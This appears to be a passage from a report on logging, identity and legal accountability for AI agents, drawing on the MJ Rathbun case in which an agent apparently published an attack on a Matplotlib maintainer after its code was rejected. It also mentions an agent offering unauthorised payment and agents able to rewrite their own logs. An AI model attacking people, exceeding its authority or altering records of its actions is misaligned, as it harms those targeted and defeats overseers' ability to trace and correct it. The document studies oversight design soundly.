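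Log A has a different weakness, since a missing entry can mean either that something didn't happen or that the software didn't record it. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest that logs may need explicit markers. The "opened 0 times" entry at 15:10 is such a marker. It indicates that the blog's software was counting openings and found none, whereas a court could not tell from a blank whether there were no openings or the software had not counted them. The exact words of the notification matter too. "Draft 17 will publish at 15:10" did not mention the accusation, but a preview of the draft's first sentence might have revealed it to her.

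### Which entries would have settled the Matplotlib dispute?

To explain the attack on Shambaugh, outsiders would have needed these entries in addition to GitHub's records.

| Missing entry | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Every message from the operator before the attack | Whether the operator ordered it |
| Any report from the agent that Matplotlib had rejected its code, and the reply | Whether the operator passed up a chance to step in |
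| Dated versions of the personality file, with the author of each edit | Who wrote "Don't stand down" |
| The first time the operator opened the attack | When leaving it up became the operator's decision |
| The model and provider used at each step | Which companies might hold copies of the instructions |

The operator's messages would have helped most. Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a complete set of messages would have shown whether the operator ordered it. Messages from only the half hour between the rejection and the attack wouldn't be enough, because the operator could have told the agent days earlier to retaliate against anyone who turned it down.

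It would have been harder to find out when the operator first read the attack. The operator followed the agent by reading its public blog, and visiting a public web page in an ordinary browser leaves no entry in the agent's log, so even a perfect log of MJ Rathbun's activity might not have shown this. An operator who wants to be able to prove what she saw, or didn't see, has to watch through a page that requires her to sign in.

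### Recorders in cars and names in trade reports

Carmakers already have to record whether a person or a machine was in control. *UN Regulation No 157* (UNECE, 2021) covers cars that can drive themselves within a lane on motorway-like roads. The driver doesn't have to steer but must be available to take over. Each car must have a recorder that logs every time the system turns on, turns off or asks the driver to take over.

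When a car's automated driving system turns off or asks the driver to take over, the car's recorder logs the reason. The system may have turned off because the driver pressed the button, steered, braked or accelerated. It may have asked the driver to take over because of a fault or an unbuckled seat belt. Under the amended text from UNECE, each entry has a time accurate to within a second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. The recorder also logs when the car reduced or suppressed the driver's input. For an agent, the equivalent would be an entry showing that the operator pressed stop and the agent carried on.

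According to Law Insider's *Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) definition*, the system is meant to show "who was requested to drive" and "who was actually driving", which can differ during a handover. The same difference arises when an AI agent asks its operator for a decision, gets no answer and goes ahead.

The car's system can't turn on unless the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during a trip, the car must ask the driver to take over. The same rule could stop an agent from acting when it can't write to its log. This wouldn't slow agents down much. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action before it ran and making a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

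The device records little about the driver's attention, though. The car looks for signs such as blinking and head movements, and treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two kinds in the last 30 seconds. The recorder makes an entry only if this leads to a takeover request. It doesn't store where the driver was looking, which investigators of the Tempe crash learned from a camera. A working group on the recorder told UNECE that the data could help settle liability, but that this was not the recorder's main purpose. New UN rules for automated vehicles also require a data recorder, according to UN News (2026).

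The trade reports that European investment firms send to their regulators go further, with a field identifying the person or computer algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, Britain's version of the rule, limits this field to trades the firm makes for itself or at its own discretion for a client. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), the report must also identify the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the order, such as which exchange to use. If both a person and an algorithm were involved, the firm must decide which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand.

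According to the regulation's preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, whoever makes an investment decision may be responsible for market abuse. The European Union's *RTS on record keeping* (2025) requires firms that deal in crypto-assets to keep a similar field.

Separating the decision to act from the decision about how to act would work well for agents. In the Davos case, Heyneman decided to seek a speaking slot and the agent decided to offer money for one. But a report on a trade that a person only watched would name the algorithm, not the person. That is tolerable in finance because the regulator knows which firm sent the report and can ask it who was in charge. Shambaugh could not have found out who was in charge of MJ Rathbun from the name of its software.

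### Can the operator rewrite the log?

MJ Rathbun's operator published a personality file that, as Shambaugh points out, may be completely made up. Engineers can make this kind of invention harder with a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code. Changing the text changes the code, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each log entry e_i depends on that entry and on the previous code:

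h_i = H(h_{i-1} ∥ e_i)

The symbol ∥ means that the software joins the two end to end. If the restaurant owner sues and the food writer deletes the log B entries that show her opening and closing draft 17, the next code and all later ones will no longer match, because the software calculated each code partly from the one before it.

She could get around this by recalculating every later code, if she controls the log. To prevent that, someone else must hold one of the original codes. The blog host could save the latest code whenever it publishes a post, and the codes in her altered log would then not match the saved one. The host would never have to see the log, since the code reveals practically nothing about the contents.

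A hash chain reveals later changes to a log, but it does not reveal entries that were false from the start or events that the software never recorded. If the food writer read draft 17 on her husband's account, the chain would preserve an incorrect record that she never opened it.

Nian and colleagues rank logs in four levels by how well they are protected against tampering. Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed at the lowest level. The second level only allows additions, the third uses hash chains, and the highest uses digital signatures, which a third party can check without trusting the system that produced the logs. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. *Right to History* (2026) reports the same weakness in widely used agent software. For example, LangGraph lets a person pause an agent but leaves no verifiable history of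 the pauses.

The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. An agent that can edit files on a computer can edit a log stored there, perhaps just while tidying up. MJ Rathbun had permission to rewrite its own personality file, so the file is poor evidence of what the operator originally wrote. A safer design puts separate software between the agent and its tools to record each request in storage the agent can't change. The operator shouldn't have sole control of that storage either, because she may have the strongest motive to alter the log.

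### Connecting the act to a person

Even a good log doesn't help a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the harm. Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that agents carry identifiers linking their actions to their users, developers and deployers. These identifiers could be limited to some outputs, such as purchases, and visible only to certain people.

Their later paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), describes an ID as an identifier for one running copy of a system, plus information about it, such as past incidents and which other agents it has created. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up maintenance records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that thieves can steal IDs, so an ID alone proves little about who sent an agent.

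Many agents now act under their user's identity. If the food writer's agent logs in with her password, the blog host can't tell her posts from the agent's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends replacing it with credentials that name both the user and the agent.

South and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It uses three tokens, which are small digital documents that other services can check:

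1. An identity provider, such as the company behind a person's email account, signs a token that identifies the user.
2. A second token identifies the agent and describes it.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, lists what the agent may do, and says when the permission expires or how to check that she hasn't withdrawn it.

A website checks all three before letting the agent in, which is strong evidence of standing permission. If Heyneman's agent had presented a token that allowed it to arrange meetings but not agree to payments, the Swiss businessman could hardly have believed it had authority to buy a sponsorship. But a delegation token doesn't show what Heyneman saw that night, because he would have signed it before going to bed.

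The system gets harder to run when agents delegate to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain trace the authority back to the original human. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several attempts to solve this problem. One ties signed authority to each request, and another lets an operator withdraw her permission without cutting off a shared agent that someone else still authorises.

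Even a complete chain would leave legal questions open. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person, and they want organisations to admit only registered agents. Without that restriction, people like MJ Rathbun's operator would have little reason to register.

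The evidence may also be split among several companies. Each company whose model MJ Rathbun used would have had only the requests that went through its own service. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a similar split after the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company behind the agent. The connection emerged only when the two companies' investigations met.

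*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the job of keeping records coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. In a large company, that could be a department with no stake in a particular dispute, but for an agent on someone's home computer, it is the operator, who can lose or invent the records.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

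The Singapore Consensus also recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. In IMDA's invented case, the logged reasoning showed the agent had recognised that it should ask Alice about the break-in. Such reasoning is much less reliable as evidence of why the agent went ahead.

A model produces its reasoning the same way it produces other text, by generating likely words. IMDA notes that this reasoning isn't a direct trace of the model's internal process and may leave out steps that affected the decision. It cites research arguing that such text doesn't explain a model's behaviour, but also an analysis by METR suggesting that the text can still be highly informative. A court could reasonably use the reasoning as a lead to check against other log entries.

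Yao's second question asks whether the agent's declared subgoals or tool calls connect the operator's goal to the harm. Tool calls are better evidence than declared subgoals, because separate software can record them as they happen, while a declared subgoal is only what the model wrote.

Investigators can test a suspected cause by running the agent again. Suppose they restore everything MJ Rathbun had as input when Matplotlib rejected its code, then run it 100 times with the line "Don't stand down" and 100 times without. If it wrote an attack in 30 runs with the line and two without (invented figures), the line probably made a difference. The test needs the exact inputs, settings and model version, so the log must record them and the provider must keep the old model available.

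Mukherjee and Chang also propose that courts rely on how a system observably works. They treat its pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care, then use these to trace fault back to the people who built or used it. This avoids relying on the model's account of itself, but studying the agent won't reveal the operator's fault if she saw the draft and did nothing.

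### Who gets to see the log?

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. For the hiring agent described earlier, these duties start in December 2027. An applicant who discovers a pattern of discrimination eight months after being rejected may find that the logs no longer exist.

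The Act specifies what a log must record about humans only for systems that identify people at a distance. Those logs must name the people who checked each match. The Act has no such requirement for hiring, so a log that omits who saw which rejections could well be lawful. Regulators can demand logs from a provider, but the Act doesn't give injured people a general right to read them. Someone affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role, and Yao suggests that the log should inform that explanation.

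The EU's Product Liability Directive lets a claimant who shows that a claim is plausible ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can also presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

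These rules apply to claims against makers and others in the supply chain. A victim who wants to know whether an operator opened a draft has to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence in national courts. The Directive also wouldn't help the restaurant owner get the developer's logs, because it doesn't compensate people for lost reputation alone.

When evidence is missing, a court can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the evidence would have counted against whoever should have produced it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't return them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the stones, they should assume the stones were the finest that would fit the setting.

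Modern courts are more cautious about electronic records. A US federal judge can tell a jury to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to keep them from the other side. That presumption might apply to a food writer who wipes her log after the restaurant owner complains, but it wouldn't apply to one whose software never recorded openings, because no records were lost.

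Yao would go further and require developers and deployers to keep tamper-evident records. A court could treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, or make the party that controlled the logging disprove the claim. This seems fair to a company that decided what its product would record, but it would be harsh on the food writer if she bought an agent with a poor log and could not improve it. MJ Rathbun's operator set up the agent's machine and could have kept everything, so holding missing logs against that operator would be fairer, though Shambaugh would first have to find someone to sue.

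### The cost of recording the watcher

A log that shows what an operator opened is also a record of her working day. An employer could use it to see how long she spent on each draft or when she left her desk. The log would also contain other people's information, such as every email the agent read.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in 2023. A customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who also worked there, wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to learn when and why they had done so. He wasn't entitled to their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the court had to consider the employees' rights.

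*When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests giving different people different views of the logs. An auditor would see permissions, software versions and overrides. An affected person would see only the action that involved them, the claimed reason for it, the provider responsible and the way to seek a remedy. Under this approach, the restaurant owner could learn at once which agent had accused him, while the record of when the food writer opened the draft would stay sealed unless a court asked for it. Hash chains make sealing safer because an outsider who holds only the codes can later confirm that nobody changed the contents.

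### Do fuller logs discourage people from looking?

Log B is worse for the food writer than log A, so if she knows that the blog records every opening, she might decide it is safer not to open drafts at all. No study appears to have tested this.

Suppose that when a harmful post goes out, the chance that she has to pay is *a* if she never opened the draft and *b* if she opened it and let it through. When she opens harmful drafts, she catches a fraction *c* of them. Opening drafts reduces her expected liability if

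(1 − c) × b < a

If she catches half, she is better off looking unless opening a draft more than doubles her chance of having to pay. But if she catches only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, she is better off not looking once *b* is more than about 16% higher than *a*. People who are bad at spotting harm are therefore the most likely to be put off looking. A clearer display would help them both by preventing harm and by making it worthwhile to look.

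Courts can also reduce the incentive by accepting ignorance less readily as an excuse. If a log shows forty unopened alerts, a court could treat that as carelessness, which would raise *a*. Courts could also give credit to an operator who opened a post late but corrected it at once, so that she would have less to fear from the record of her opening it.

Software could also make it harder to run an agent without watching it. Under the UN's lane-keeping rules, the car warns an unavailable driver and asks them to take over if the warning goes unanswered for 15 seconds. Similarly, an agent could stop publishing if nobody had opened any of its last ten posts. An operator might open all ten without reading them, but the log would show if she had opened them all in ten seconds.
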